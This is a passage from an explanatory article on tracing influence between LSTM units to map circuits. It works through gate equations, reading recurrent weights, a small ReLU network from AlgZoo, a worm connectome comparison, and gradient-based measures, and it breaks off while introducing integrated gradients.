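# Tracing influence between LSTM units to map circuits across time

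## LSTM units, their gates and the network unrolled in time

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network, which means it processes a sequence one item at a time and carries numbers from each step to the next. The items can be characters, words or slices of audio. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and in the 2010s it became a standard tool for language modelling, translation, and speech and handwriting recognition. An LSTM layer consists of units, often several hundred, each with its own small memory.

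The value in one unit can also change how much another unit keeps in memory or passes on. Tracing influence means finding which units set a given unit's value and which units that value then changes. By doing this for enough units, researchers can try to map the circuit behind a particular ability, such as remembering across several words whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural.

Transformers, the design behind most of today's large language models, now do much of the work that LSTMs used to do. Recurrent networks are still staple models for sequences, according to *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Researchers also still study how trained recurrent networks work internally, including one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

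### What happens inside one unit

The simplest recurrent networks recompute their whole state at every step. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, illustrate the problem with this using a network with a single recurrent unit. The same weight multiplies the unit's value at each step, so the effect of an early input shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber addressed this by giving each unit a memory that passes from one step to the next with a fixed weight of one. In 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a gate that lets the network clear this memory.

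The version in common use today is the one in PyTorch's *LSTM*, the reference page of a widely used software library. Take unit $i$ at time step $t$. It receives the current input $x_t$ and the outputs $h_{t-1}$ that all the units in its layer produced one step earlier. Four weighted sums of these numbers give three gates and an update candidate:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_{i,t} &= \sigma\Big(\sum_k U^f_{ik}\,x_{k,t} + \sum_j W^f_{ij}\,h_{j,t-1} + b^f_i\Big) && \text{forget gate}\\
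n_{i,t} &= \sigma\Big(\sum_k U^n_{ik}\,x_{k,t} + \sum_j W^n_{ij}\,h_{j,t-1} + b^n_i\Big) && \text{input gate}\\
o_{i,t} &= \sigma\Big(\sum_k U^o_{ik}\,x_{k,t} + \sum_j W^o_{ij}\,h_{j,t-1} + b^o_i\Big) && \text{output gate}\\
g_{i,t} &= \tanh\Big(\sum_k U^g_{ik}\,x_{k,t} + \sum_j W^g_{ij}\,h_{j,t-1} + b^g_i\Big) && \text{update candidate}
\end{aligned}
$$

Two more lines then give the unit's memory and its output:

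$$
c_{i,t} = f_{i,t}\,c_{i,t-1} + n_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}, \qquad h_{i,t} = o_{i,t}\,\tanh(c_{i,t})
$$

The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. $W^f_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection *to* unit $i$'s forget gate *from* unit $j$; some papers reverse the order of the two indices. The $U$ weights apply to the input, and each $b$ is a constant. All of them stay the same at every step. (Most papers write $i$ for the input gate. Since $i$ already stands for the unit, the input gate has the letter $n$ in these equations.)

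The cell state $c_{i,t}$ is the number the unit keeps in memory. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state the unit keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The update candidate is a proposed new value, and the input gate sets how much of that value the unit adds to its memory. The output gate sets how much of the memory the unit passes to the rest of the network as its output $h_{i,t}$.

Suppose a unit holds a cell state of 2, its forget gate is at 0.9, its input gate is at 0.5 and its candidate is −0.4. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. With this cell state, the unit outputs about 0.83 if its output gate is at 0.9, but only about 0.09 if the gate is at 0.1. Other units receive only this output, so a unit can hold a large value for many steps with little effect on them, then affect them strongly once its output gate opens.

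### How one unit reaches another

In these equations, unit $j$ appears in unit $i$'s update only through its output from the previous step, $h_{j,t-1}$. That output appears in four places, each with its own weight.

| Where unit $j$'s output enters unit $i$ | What it changes | When it makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | How much of its old cell state unit $i$ keeps | Unit $i$'s old cell state is near zero |
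| Input gate | How much of the candidate unit $i$ adds to memory | The candidate is near zero |
| Update candidate | The value on offer for adding | The input gate is near zero |
| Output gate | How much of its cell state unit $i$ passes on at this step | Unit $i$'s cell state is near zero |

Changing a gate's input also has little effect when the gate is already close to 0 or 1, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat there. So although the weight from $j$ to $i$ is fixed, the size of its effect depends on the state of both units at that moment. Unlike the other three entry points, the output gate has no effect on unit $i$'s memory at that step.

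Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each. Each layer has four recurrent weights per pair of units, which makes 650 × 650 × 4, or about 1.7 million.

Unit $i$'s cell state appears only in that unit's own equations. It carries over into the unit's next cell state, scaled only by the forget gate, and it feeds the unit's output. That output also returns to the unit's own gates and candidate at the next step through the weights $W_{ii}$, which gives the unit a second way to influence itself. Influence between two units in the same layer therefore always passes through an output and takes at least one time step. Between layers there is no such delay, because the second layer takes the first layer's output at step $t$ as its own input at step $t$.

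Some versions of the LSTM break these rules, so one should check for them before tracing anything. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) describes the main ones. Peephole connections run from a unit's cell state straight to its own gates, even when its output gate is closed, so they add a route within the unit but none between units. The 1997 design also had links between units that bypassed the output, because every gate received the values of all the gates at the previous step. According to Greff and colleagues, that feature did not appear in any of the later papers. A more practical concern is a PyTorch option that passes the outputs through a further weight matrix before other units receive them. With that option on, one has to multiply two matrices to get the connection from $j$ to $i$ for each gate, instead of reading off a single number.

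### The network unrolled in time

A recurrent network has loops, so unit A can affect unit B, which then affects unit A. In a drawing with one dot per unit, it is hard to tell which effect came first. People usually solve this by unrolling the network, which means drawing a separate copy of every unit for each time step, in columns from left to right. Arrows within a layer run from one column to the next, and arrows from a lower layer to a higher one stay within a column. No arrow points backwards, so every influence has a start and an end. Lipton and colleagues describe the unrolled network as a deep network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer.

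If A, B and C are units in the same layer, a change to A's cell state at step 1 could alter B's cell state at step 3 in several ways. A's output at step 1 might change what B writes at step 2, and B might then keep the result until step 3. A might instead keep the change in its own memory until step 2 and pass it to B from there. Or A's output might change C at step 2, and C's output might change B at step 3. Each of these is a path, a chain of connections in the unrolled network from a source at one step to a target at a later step. The lag is the number of steps between the source's activity and the effect measured in the target, and it is two for all three paths. The first two paths involve only A and B, and differ only in which of them stores the change.

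*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) gives a workable definition of influence. One thing influences another if changing only the first changes the second. A unit's incoming influence is the effect other units have on it, and its outgoing influence is the effect it has on others. The influence of A on B is outgoing for A and incoming for B, but the two searches run in opposite directions through the unrolled network. Finding what set B at step 3 means working back through earlier columns, while finding what A affected means working forward.

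Suppose we set A's cell state to zero at step 1, let the network run freely, and find that B's cell state at step 3 is 0.5 lower than before. This drop is the total effect, meaning the whole change in the target when the source changes. If we repeat the experiment but hold C at its values from the original run, B drops by only 0.2. That 0.2 is the direct effect, which remains when chosen intermediate units are held fixed, and the other 0.3 is the indirect effect, which passes through those units. The split is not always this clean, because gates multiply values together. An effect is direct only relative to the units held fixed, since an effect that remains when C is fixed may still pass through another unit, D.

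Researchers can estimate these effects by reading the weights, taking derivatives of the equations above, or intervening on the running network, as in the example. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every unit's state at one step with respect to every unit's state at an earlier step. Interventions include ablation, which replaces a unit's activity with a fixed value, such as zero or its average, and patching, which replaces it with the value the unit takes on a different input.

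The aim of measuring these influences is to build a circuit map, a graph of units and the influences between them that is claimed to carry out a task. There are too many paths to list them all. In a layer of 650 units, 650 × 650, or 422,500, chains of units connect one given unit to another at a lag of three steps, even before counting the four entry points at each link. Lu and colleagues reduced the number of paths by treating each gate of a whole layer as one node. They counted 16 paths from a subject to an adjacent verb in the two-layer model that Lakretz and colleagues had studied. With a three-word phrase such as "near the car" between the subject and verb, there were 6,946 paths, and one extra adverb raised the number to 41,561.

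### What the early studies of single units left open

Interest in single LSTM units grew out of the simpler question of whether any of them were interpretable. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high on each line and decayed slowly until the line ended, so it acted as a line-length counter. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose as blocks of code became more deeply indented. The training procedure could directly pick up dependencies of at most 100 characters, but one cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters.

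Karpathy and colleagues also recorded how often each gate was nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). They found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time, and described the units with these gates as nearly perfect integrators, which keep adding to their memory and lose hardly any of it. The 0.9 threshold is loose for that claim, because a unit with its forget gate at 0.99 retains about 60% of an old value after 50 steps, while a unit at 0.9 retains about 0.5%. Still, this finding and the quotation cell together suggest that the cause of a unit's present value can lie far back in the sequence.

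Colouring text in this way shows what a cell's value correlates with, but not which other units produced that value or how it affects the network afterwards.

Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI got part of the way to the second of these in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the standard design, with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, again to predict the next character. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at 1 while the network generated text produced mostly positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced mostly negative ones.

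Intervening on the sentiment unit by fixing its value showed that it affects what the network writes, but didn't show how. The effect could run straight to the predicted characters or through any number of other units. The intervention also didn't show what sets the unit's value. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's post about the work, includes the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The unit moved in the negative direction after "lost" and then moved further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" carries no sentiment. Perhaps other units had stored something about the sentence and released it at the full stop, but we can't tell from the sentiment unit's values alone.

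Radford and colleagues called it an open question why a single unit comes to represent a concept. They suggested that the LSTM's equations might play a role, since the gates act on each unit's memory separately, but they did not test this. If they are right, single units are a natural place to start tracing influence.

The gap was well known at the time. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), which presented a tool for matching each unit with the words that most excite it, noted that there was still no thorough understanding of how information is distributed across the units and updated. Lakretz and colleagues encountered the same gap in 2019, after finding two units that store whether a subject is singular or plural and working out when those units' gates must open and close to protect the stored value from the nouns that follow. They wrote that it "remains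 unclear" how the network controls those gates, and looked for the answer in the weights from other units.

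## Reading influence from the recurrent weights

Recurrent weights are the easiest evidence of influence between units to obtain, because they stay fixed after training and a researcher can read them from the model file without running the network on any text. Within a layer, one unit can influence another only through at least one recurrent weight, so the weights are a sensible place to look for candidates, such as the units that control the gates of the two number units Lakretz and colleagues found.

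### Reading the connections of one LSTM unit

The weights into a target unit $i$ are in row $i$ of each of the four recurrent matrices, $W^f$, $W^n$, $W^o$ and $W^g$. In a layer of 650 units, this gives four lists of 650 numbers, one for each place where other units' outputs enter the target. The weights from a source unit $j$ to other units are in column $j$ of the same matrices. Because the matrices are square, confusing rows with columns swaps incoming and outgoing influence without producing an error. First-layer units reach a second-layer target through the $U$ matrices, which can be read the same way.

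Unit $j$ contributes $W^f_{ij}\,h_j$ to the forget gate of unit $i$, so the next step is to multiply each weight by the source unit's typical output. A weight of 3 from a unit whose output stays near 0.05 contributes 0.15, while a weight of 0.5 from a unit at 0.9 contributes 0.45. Lakretz and colleagues used each source's maximal activity during sentences such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", and reported that the scaling did not change their conclusions. The maximum can mislead if a source reaches it only once. The average is worse, because a unit that swings between −0.9 and 0.9 averages zero. A source that always sits at 0.8 has a large average but works like a constant, so the spread of the source's output is probably the better scale for finding what makes the target change.

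Whether 0.45 is large depends on the target's other inputs. The usual measure is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between one scaled weight and the average of all the weights entering the same gate. Lakretz and colleagues highlighted weights with a z-score beyond 3 in either direction, and the weights from a unit that tracks sentence structure to the number units' gates were far beyond that. But a cut-off of 3 is loose for a blind search, because if the weights followed a bell curve, about two in every 650 would pass it by chance.

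The last step is to read the sign, separately for each entry point and always for the weight and the source's output together.

| Entry point | Weight × source output is positive | Weight × source output is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | The unit keeps more of its old cell state | It keeps less |
| Input gate | The unit adds more of the candidate | It adds less |
| Update candidate | The value on offer goes up | The value on offer goes down |
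| Output gate | The unit passes on more of its cell state | It passes on less |

A positive weight to a forget gate pushes the gate towards open only while the source unit's output is positive. The two number units have positive weights to each other's input and forget gates, but both units are negative between the subject and the verb, so each pushes the other's gates towards closed. Lakretz and colleagues describe them as mutually inhibiting. Opening a forget gate also doesn't necessarily raise the cell state, since a cell state of −2 stays more negative when more of it is kept.

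Influence can also be read from a unit's outgoing weights. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) studied the same language model as Lakretz and colleagues. They converted each second-layer unit's 1,300 weights to the input and forget gates of its layer to z-scores, and found that 258 of the layer's 845,000 such weights had z-scores beyond 5. A bell curve would give fewer than one, so a few connections are far stronger than the rest.

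Chien and colleagues tested whether units with long memories also have more of these strong connections. To measure a unit's memory, they fed the network the same words after two different openings and timed how long the unit's values in the two runs took to converge. Units with longer memories did have more strong connections, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was 0.24 in a character-level LSTM, and they found no such correlation in an LSTM with 100 units per layer or in the related gated recurrent unit network. They also used the strongest weights to identify a group of "controller" units.

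Z-scores computed over one source unit's outgoing weights do not change when all those weights are multiplied by the unit's activity. A nearly silent unit can therefore have as many "strong" connections as a very active one. Counting these connections summarizes the weights but gives little information about how much signal each unit sends through them.

### A circuit read from the weights of a ReLU network

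The discussion so far has treated each weight separately. The clearest recent example of reading several together comes from a network simpler than an LSTM. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and then has to give the position of the second largest. It has 16 units and 432 weights: 16 from the input, 256 between units and 160 to the ten possible answers. It is right 95.3% of the time on numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution.

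The network has no gates and no separate cell state. Its whole update is

$$
h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W h_{t-1} + w\,x_t\big),
$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Each pair of units has a single weight in each direction instead of four, and a value survives to the next step only if the recurrent weights send it back.

Raw weights are even less informative here than in an LSTM. One can multiply everything entering a ReLU unit from outside by ten, divide everything it sends to other units and to the answers by ten, and get a network that behaves identically. ARC therefore rescaled the units before comparing weights. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 turned out to receive almost nothing from the other 14 units. Their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1, which gives

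$$
u_{2,t} \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{2,t-1} + u_{4,t-1}), \qquad
u_{4,t} \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - u_{2,t-1} - u_{4,t-1}).
$$

Let $M_t$ be the largest of zero and the first $t$ inputs. The claim is that unit 2 holds $M_{t-1}$, the running maximum one step earlier, and unit 4 holds $M_t - M_{t-1}$, the amount the newest input raised it. If so, their values always add up to $M_t$.

The proof is by induction on the time step. Before any input, both units and $M_0$ are zero, so the units add up to $M_0$. Suppose the two units add up to $M_{t-1}$ after $t-1$ inputs. At the next step, unit 2 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_{t-1})$, which equals $M_{t-1}$ because the running maximum is never negative. Unit 4 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - M_{t-1})$. For any two numbers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b$, so unit 4 equals $\max(x_t, M_{t-1}) - M_{t-1}$, which is $M_t - M_{t-1}$. The two units therefore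 add up to $M_t$.

Three more units build on this pair:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_{6,t} &\approx \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{2,t-1} - x_t)\\
u_{7,t} &\approx \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{2,t-1} + u_{4,t-1} - x_t)\\
u_{1,t} &\approx \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{2,t-1} + u_{4,t-1} + u_{6,t-1} - u_{7,t-1} - x_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Unit 7's first two terms add up to $M_{t-1}$, so it holds $M_t - x_t$, the distance from the newest input up to the maximum. Unit 6 receives only unit 2, which is a step behind, so it measures the same distance to a maximum that leaves out the previous input, $x_{t-1}$. By the same identity, unit 1 measures the distance to a maximum that leaves out $x_{t-2}$.

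The inputs 0.5, 2.0, 0.8 and 1.1 show the units at work, with the weights taken as exactly 0, 1 and −1.

| Newest input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

After the fourth input, unit 7 is at 0.9, so 1.1 is not the largest number so far. Unit 1 is at zero, so no number except the 2.0 from two steps earlier is larger than 1.1. Together these values establish that 1.1 is the second largest, which is the number the network has to identify. ARC also built a network by hand, with 22 units, around maxima that each leave out one input. It reaches 99% accuracy.

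### Where the reading stops

The method worked for these five units because nearly all of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other 11 units have many sizeable connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the version built by hand. The formulas are also approximate. Unit 1 depends on four other units that each have small errors, and ARC notes that these errors matter more as the units get more complex, but did not track how they add up.

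ARC does not claim to understand this network fully. Its demanding standard is that an explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without just testing it on examples. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that it believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. A partial circuit can be correct without meeting this standard, but the five-unit account does not explain how the full network gets 95.3% of its answers right.

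Readers who replied to ARC got further by running the network as well as reading its weights. One of them studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input each receives from the other units is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This sum fitted the measured values with $R^2 = 0.992$, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets, but the reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce it.

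Another reader, Martin Keane, switched units off and found that almost every removal badly hurt accuracy, so the 11 units that are hard to interpret do contribute. He first sorted most of the units into types he named comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons. He later described the combined state of all the units as moving along a spiral, where the position on the spiral encodes a number's position in the sequence. A shift about a quarter as large separates cases where the largest number comes first from cases where the second largest does. Another commenter asked whether he could use this account to estimate accuracy, deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

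In reply, Keane reported that the set of units ReLU leaves active is quite stable after a large input. Knowing this set, he could drop the inactive units from the recurrent matrix at each step and multiply the resulting matrices into one matrix for the rest of the sequence. This combined matrix depends on the positions and order of the two largest numbers. When the largest comes first, three directions in the matrix account for 94–98% of the variation in the answers. When it comes second, one direction accounts for 87–93%. Keane's analysis takes the pattern of active units as given, and that pattern depends on the input.

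### Why a large weight can have little effect

An LSTM's gates make this dependence on the input stronger. A small change in a gate's total input changes the gate's value in proportion to the slope of $\sigma$, which is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. The slope is 0.25 at a gate value of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same weight has about 25 times less effect at 0.99. For example, if a source adds 2 to the total input of a target's forget gate, the gate moves from 0.50 to 0.88 when the total was 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 when it was 5.

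The second case matters because the forget gate multiplies the cell state again at every step. With the gate at 0.993, the unit retains about 71% of an old value after 50 steps. If the source stays active throughout and holds the gate at 0.999, the unit retains about 96%. A change that looks negligible at one step can therefore determine whether a memory lasts to the end of a paragraph. The same change in an output gate would not build up this way, since that gate acts afresh on the cell state each time.

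A source's output can also be near zero because its output gate is closed. *Working Memory Connections for LSTM* (2021) points out that in the standard design the cell state cannot open that gate, so the network has to learn which input should open it. Scaling the weights by the source's maximum output corrects for units whose output is always small, but it doesn't account for timing, since a unit's output may be large only at steps when the target's gates barely respond.

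Inputs can cancel as well. In the AlgZoo network, unit 1 receives weights of +1 from units 2 and 4 and −1 from unit 7, all among its strongest. The first two bring in the running maximum, and unit 7 brings in the running maximum minus the previous input. The maximum drops out and only the previous input is left:

$$
M_{t-1} - (M_{t-1} - x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1}.
$$

In the worked example, when 1.1 arrives, the three contributions are 2.0, 0 and −1.2. They add up to 0.8, which is the previous input, so the 2.0 does not appear in the total. Anyone who looked only at the weight from unit 2 would wrongly conclude that the running maximum drives unit 1 directly. In a layer of 650 units, it is just as easy to overlook many small inputs that have a large combined effect. A hundred inputs of 0.05 with the same sign outweigh a single input of 1, though none of the hundred would stand out in a ranking.

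Weight reading still works well when a few connections dominate and the source unit's activity is known. Lakretz and colleagues used it to find a plausible controller for their number units, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, used it on the small weight grids of a network that plays Sokoban. But a weight describes only a single step between two units, and researchers often want to know what happens several steps later, after the signal has spread through the layer.

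### Wiring and measured signals in a worm

Neuroscientists have compared wiring with measured influence in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Researchers had already mapped the connections between the 188 neurons in its head. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate these neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of the measured pairs, or 6%, passed their test for a reliable response.

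A direct connection made a response more likely, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs passed a separate test for having *no* functional connection, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Randi and colleagues also simulated the responses that the wiring should produce along all routes, and the predictions agreed poorly with the measurements. Fitting the strength and sign of every wired connection to the data improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

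Part of the reason is that worm neurons also signal outside the wiring, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. Stimulating a neuron called RID, which has few, weak outgoing connections, produced strong responses in neurons that the wiring model predicted would not respond. Those responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release. Some of the mismatch may also come from the model's assumptions about timing and how neurons respond.

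LSTMs don't have these problems. The weights give the exact strength and sign of every connection, there is no signalling outside them, and running the equations on a given input fully reproduces the network's behaviour. But as in the worm, a connection is different from the effect of using it. Randi and colleagues stress that their atlas records signals arriving over all routes, and that a neuron with a weak or slow direct connection to another can still affect it quickly and strongly through other neurons. Functionally connected worm neurons were on average 2.1 connections apart by the shortest route. In an LSTM layer, almost every unit connects directly to every other, so the shortest route is nearly always a single step, and its length doesn't show which route carries the effect.

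## Measuring influence with gradients

The derivative of target unit $i$'s cell state with respect to source unit $j$'s output is how much the cell state changes relative to a very small change in that output. A gradient is a list of these derivatives, one for each possible source. Unlike a weight, a derivative depends on the state of the target's gates and memory at a particular moment. It differs from step to step and from sentence to sentence, so one has to run the network on text before computing it.

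### The derivative over one step

Unit $i$'s new cell state is $f_{i,t}\,c_{i,t-1} + n_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}$. Unit $j$'s previous output enters the forget gate, the input gate and the update candidate, and the product rule gives one term for each:

$$
\frac{\partial c_{i,t}}{\partial h_{j,t-1}} =
\underbrace{c_{i,t-1}\,f_{i,t}(1-f_{i,t})\,W^f_{ij}}_{\text{forget gate}}
+ \underbrace{g_{i,t}\,n_{i,t}(1-n_{i,t})\,W^n_{ij}}_{\text{input gate}}
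+ \underbrace{n_{i,t}\,(1-g_{i,t}^2)\,W^g_{ij}}_{\text{update candidate}}
$$

Each term is the product of the weight, the slope of the squashing function ($\sigma(1-\sigma)$ for a gate, $1-\tanh^2$ for the candidate), and the number that the gate or candidate multiplies in the update.

The unit in the earlier example has an old cell state of 2, a forget gate at 0.9, an input gate at 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4. If all four weights from unit $j$ equal 1, the forget-gate term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the input-gate term is −0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.10, and the candidate term is 0.5 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.42. These terms add up to 0.50, so raising $j$'s output by 0.01 raises the cell state by about 0.005. The input-gate term is negative although its weight is positive, because opening the gate further lets in more of a negative candidate.

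Unit $i$'s own output has one more term, since $j$ also reaches the output gate:

$$
\frac{\partial h_{i,t}}{\partial h_{j,t-1}} =
\tanh(c_{i,t})\,o_{i,t}(1-o_{i,t})\,W^o_{ij}
+ o_{i,t}\,\big(1-\tanh^2(c_{i,t})\big)\,\frac{\partial c_{i,t}}{\partial h_{j,t-1}}
$$

With the output gate at 0.9 and the new cell state at 1.6, the output-gate term is 0.083 and the contribution through memory is 0.068. The 0.50 shrinks to 0.068 mostly because $\tanh$ is fairly flat at 1.6.

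*Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) derives these terms for a full LSTM to study how far back in a sequence a network can learn to look. The formulas for a source in the layer below have the same form, with $U$ weights in place of $W$ weights. *Hyperpruning* (2025), a paper on finding good smaller versions of recurrent networks, gives these derivatives for stacked LSTMs.

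### Multiplying Jacobians to reach longer lags

A layer of 650 units carries 1,300 numbers from one step to the next, an output and a cell state for each unit. The one-step Jacobian $J_t$ is therefore a table of 1,300 × 1,300 derivatives, in four blocks:

$$
J_t = \begin{bmatrix}
\partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1} & \partial h_t/\partial c_{t-1}\\
\partial c_t/\partial h_{t-1} & \partial c_t/\partial c_{t-1}
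\end{bmatrix}
$$

The two formulas above fill the left half. The right half is zero except on the diagonals of its two blocks, because each cell state appears only in its own unit's equations. A cell state's derivative with respect to its previous value is the forget gate, $f_{i,t}$.

To get from step $s$ to a later step $t$, one multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps between, with the latest on the left: $J_t\,J_{t-1}\cdots J_{s+1}$. At a lag of two steps, the entry for unit $j$'s output and unit $i$'s cell state is

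$$
\frac{\partial c_{i,t}}{\partial h_{j,t-2}} =
f_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial c_{i,t-1}}{\partial h_{j,t-2}}
+ \sum_k \frac{\partial c_{i,t}}{\partial h_{k,t-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{k,t-1}}{\partial h_{j,t-2}}
$$

The forget-gate term covers signals that reach unit $i$ at step $t-1$ and stay in its memory. The sum covers signals that reach any unit $k$ at step $t-1$ and travel on from its output. The entry adds up all these routes, so it measures the total effect of a very small change. The same product can also be split into separate paths, as Lu and colleagues did.

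It is easy to misread the Jacobian when the source is a cell state. The table treats a unit's output and its cell state at the same step as two independent numbers. The entry for unit $j$'s cell state and unit $i$'s next cell state is therefore exactly zero, even if $j$ strongly controls $i$, because the entry leaves out the output that $j$ computes from its cell state. To include it, one adds a second part:

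$$
\text{effect of } c_{j,s} \;=\; \frac{\partial c_{i,t}}{\partial c_{j,s}} + o_{j,s}\big(1-\tanh^2(c_{j,s})\big)\frac{\partial c_{i,t}}{\partial h_{j,s}}
$$

### One backward pass or one forward pass

To find what influenced one target, researchers start from a row of 1,300 numbers that has a 1 at the target and zeros elsewhere, and multiply it by $J_t$, then $J_{t-1}$, and so on. After each multiplication, the row contains the target's derivatives with respect to every unit one step further back. This avoids computing the full product of these tables, which researchers rarely need. It is the same backpropagation that trains the network, except that it starts from a chosen unit instead of the training error. On a 20-word sentence, one backward pass from a unit at the last word gives 1,300 derivatives at each of the 19 earlier words, or 24,700 in all.

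To find what one source goes on to influence, they start from a column with a 1 at the source and multiply in the other direction, from the source's step onwards. In practice this means carrying a small change, written $\delta$, through the LSTM's equations alongside the ordinary values:

$$
\delta c_{i,t} = f_{i,t}\,\delta c_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t-1}\,\delta f_{i,t} + g_{i,t}\,\delta n_{i,t} + n_{i,t}\,\delta g_{i,t}
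$$

Changes in the previous outputs produce changes in the gates and the candidate through the weights and slopes. One forward-mode pass gives the source's effect on every unit at every later step. *Hessian-free Optimization for Learning Deep Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) carries changes through an LSTM with peephole connections the same way, but starts from a change in the weights instead of a change in one unit.

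A forward-mode or backward pass takes about one multiplication per step for each of the layer's 1.7 million recurrent weights, roughly as many as running the layer itself. Multiplying full Jacobians takes as much computation as 1,300 passes, or about 2.2 billion multiplications per step. One backward pass can find everything that influenced one target, while forward mode would take a separate pass for each of the 24,700 sources. The backward pass needs more storage because it uses every step's gates and cell states in reverse order. A forward-mode pass can run alongside the network and discard each step's values after using them.

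PyTorch's built-in LSTM returns the outputs at every step but only the last cell state, so getting derivatives for cell states in the middle of a sentence requires running the equations one step at a time.

### Why a nearly open gate hides its controller

Circuit tracing often involves working out what would happen if a source were silent. A derivative describes the effect of very small changes in the source, which can be very different from the effect of silencing it.

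Suppose unit B starts with a cell state of 1 and writes nothing new, so only its forget gate determines how much remains. The gate depends only on unit A's output $h$, with a weight of 4, so $f = \sigma(4h)$. A's output stays at 1 for five steps. (A real LSTM output can only approach 1, but using 1 simplifies the arithmetic.) The gate is $\sigma(4) = 0.982$ at each step, so B's cell state ends at $0.982^5 = 0.913$.

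The derivative of the final memory with respect to A's output at any one of the five steps is the gate's slope times the weight, times the forget gates of the other four steps:

$$
4 \times 0.982 \times (1-0.982) \times 0.982^4 \approx 0.066
$$

The gradient therefore predicts that silencing A at that step, which changes its output from 1 to 0, will reduce B's memory by 0.066. In fact, the gate falls to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and B's memory ends at $0.982^4 \times 0.5 = 0.465$. The actual reduction is 0.448, nearly seven times the prediction.

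The derivative is correct for small changes. If A's output drops by only 0.01, the gradient predicts a loss of 0.00066 and the true loss is 0.00067. The estimate is inaccurate for a drop all the way to 0 because $\sigma$ saturates, meaning it flattens near 0 and 1. The slope at 0.982 does not reflect the steep part of the curve that A's output would cross as it fell to 0.

This failure is a problem for mapping circuits across time because the forget gate of a long-lasting memory has to stay close to 1. The units that protect such a memory can therefore look unimportant in the gradient just when they are keeping the gate near 1. The update candidate also saturates near −1 and 1, as does the output of a unit with a large cell state. At a cell state of 3, the derivative $1-\tanh^2$ is about 0.01, so a small change in the cell state barely changes the output.

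The gradient can also overestimate influence. If A's output is 0 at one of the steps, the derivative there is 0.930. This predicts that raising the output to 1 will add 0.930 to B's final memory, but it adds 0.448.

### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to measure the slope all along the way from 0 to 1. In the example, the slopes at five evenly spaced values of A's output at the chosen step, with the other four steps left alone, are:

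| A's output at that step | Forget gate | Derivative of B's final memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.930 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.391 |
| 0.75 | 0.953 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.066 |

Averaging these slopes, with the two end values counted half, gives 0.447. With more points, the average approaches the exact answer:

$$
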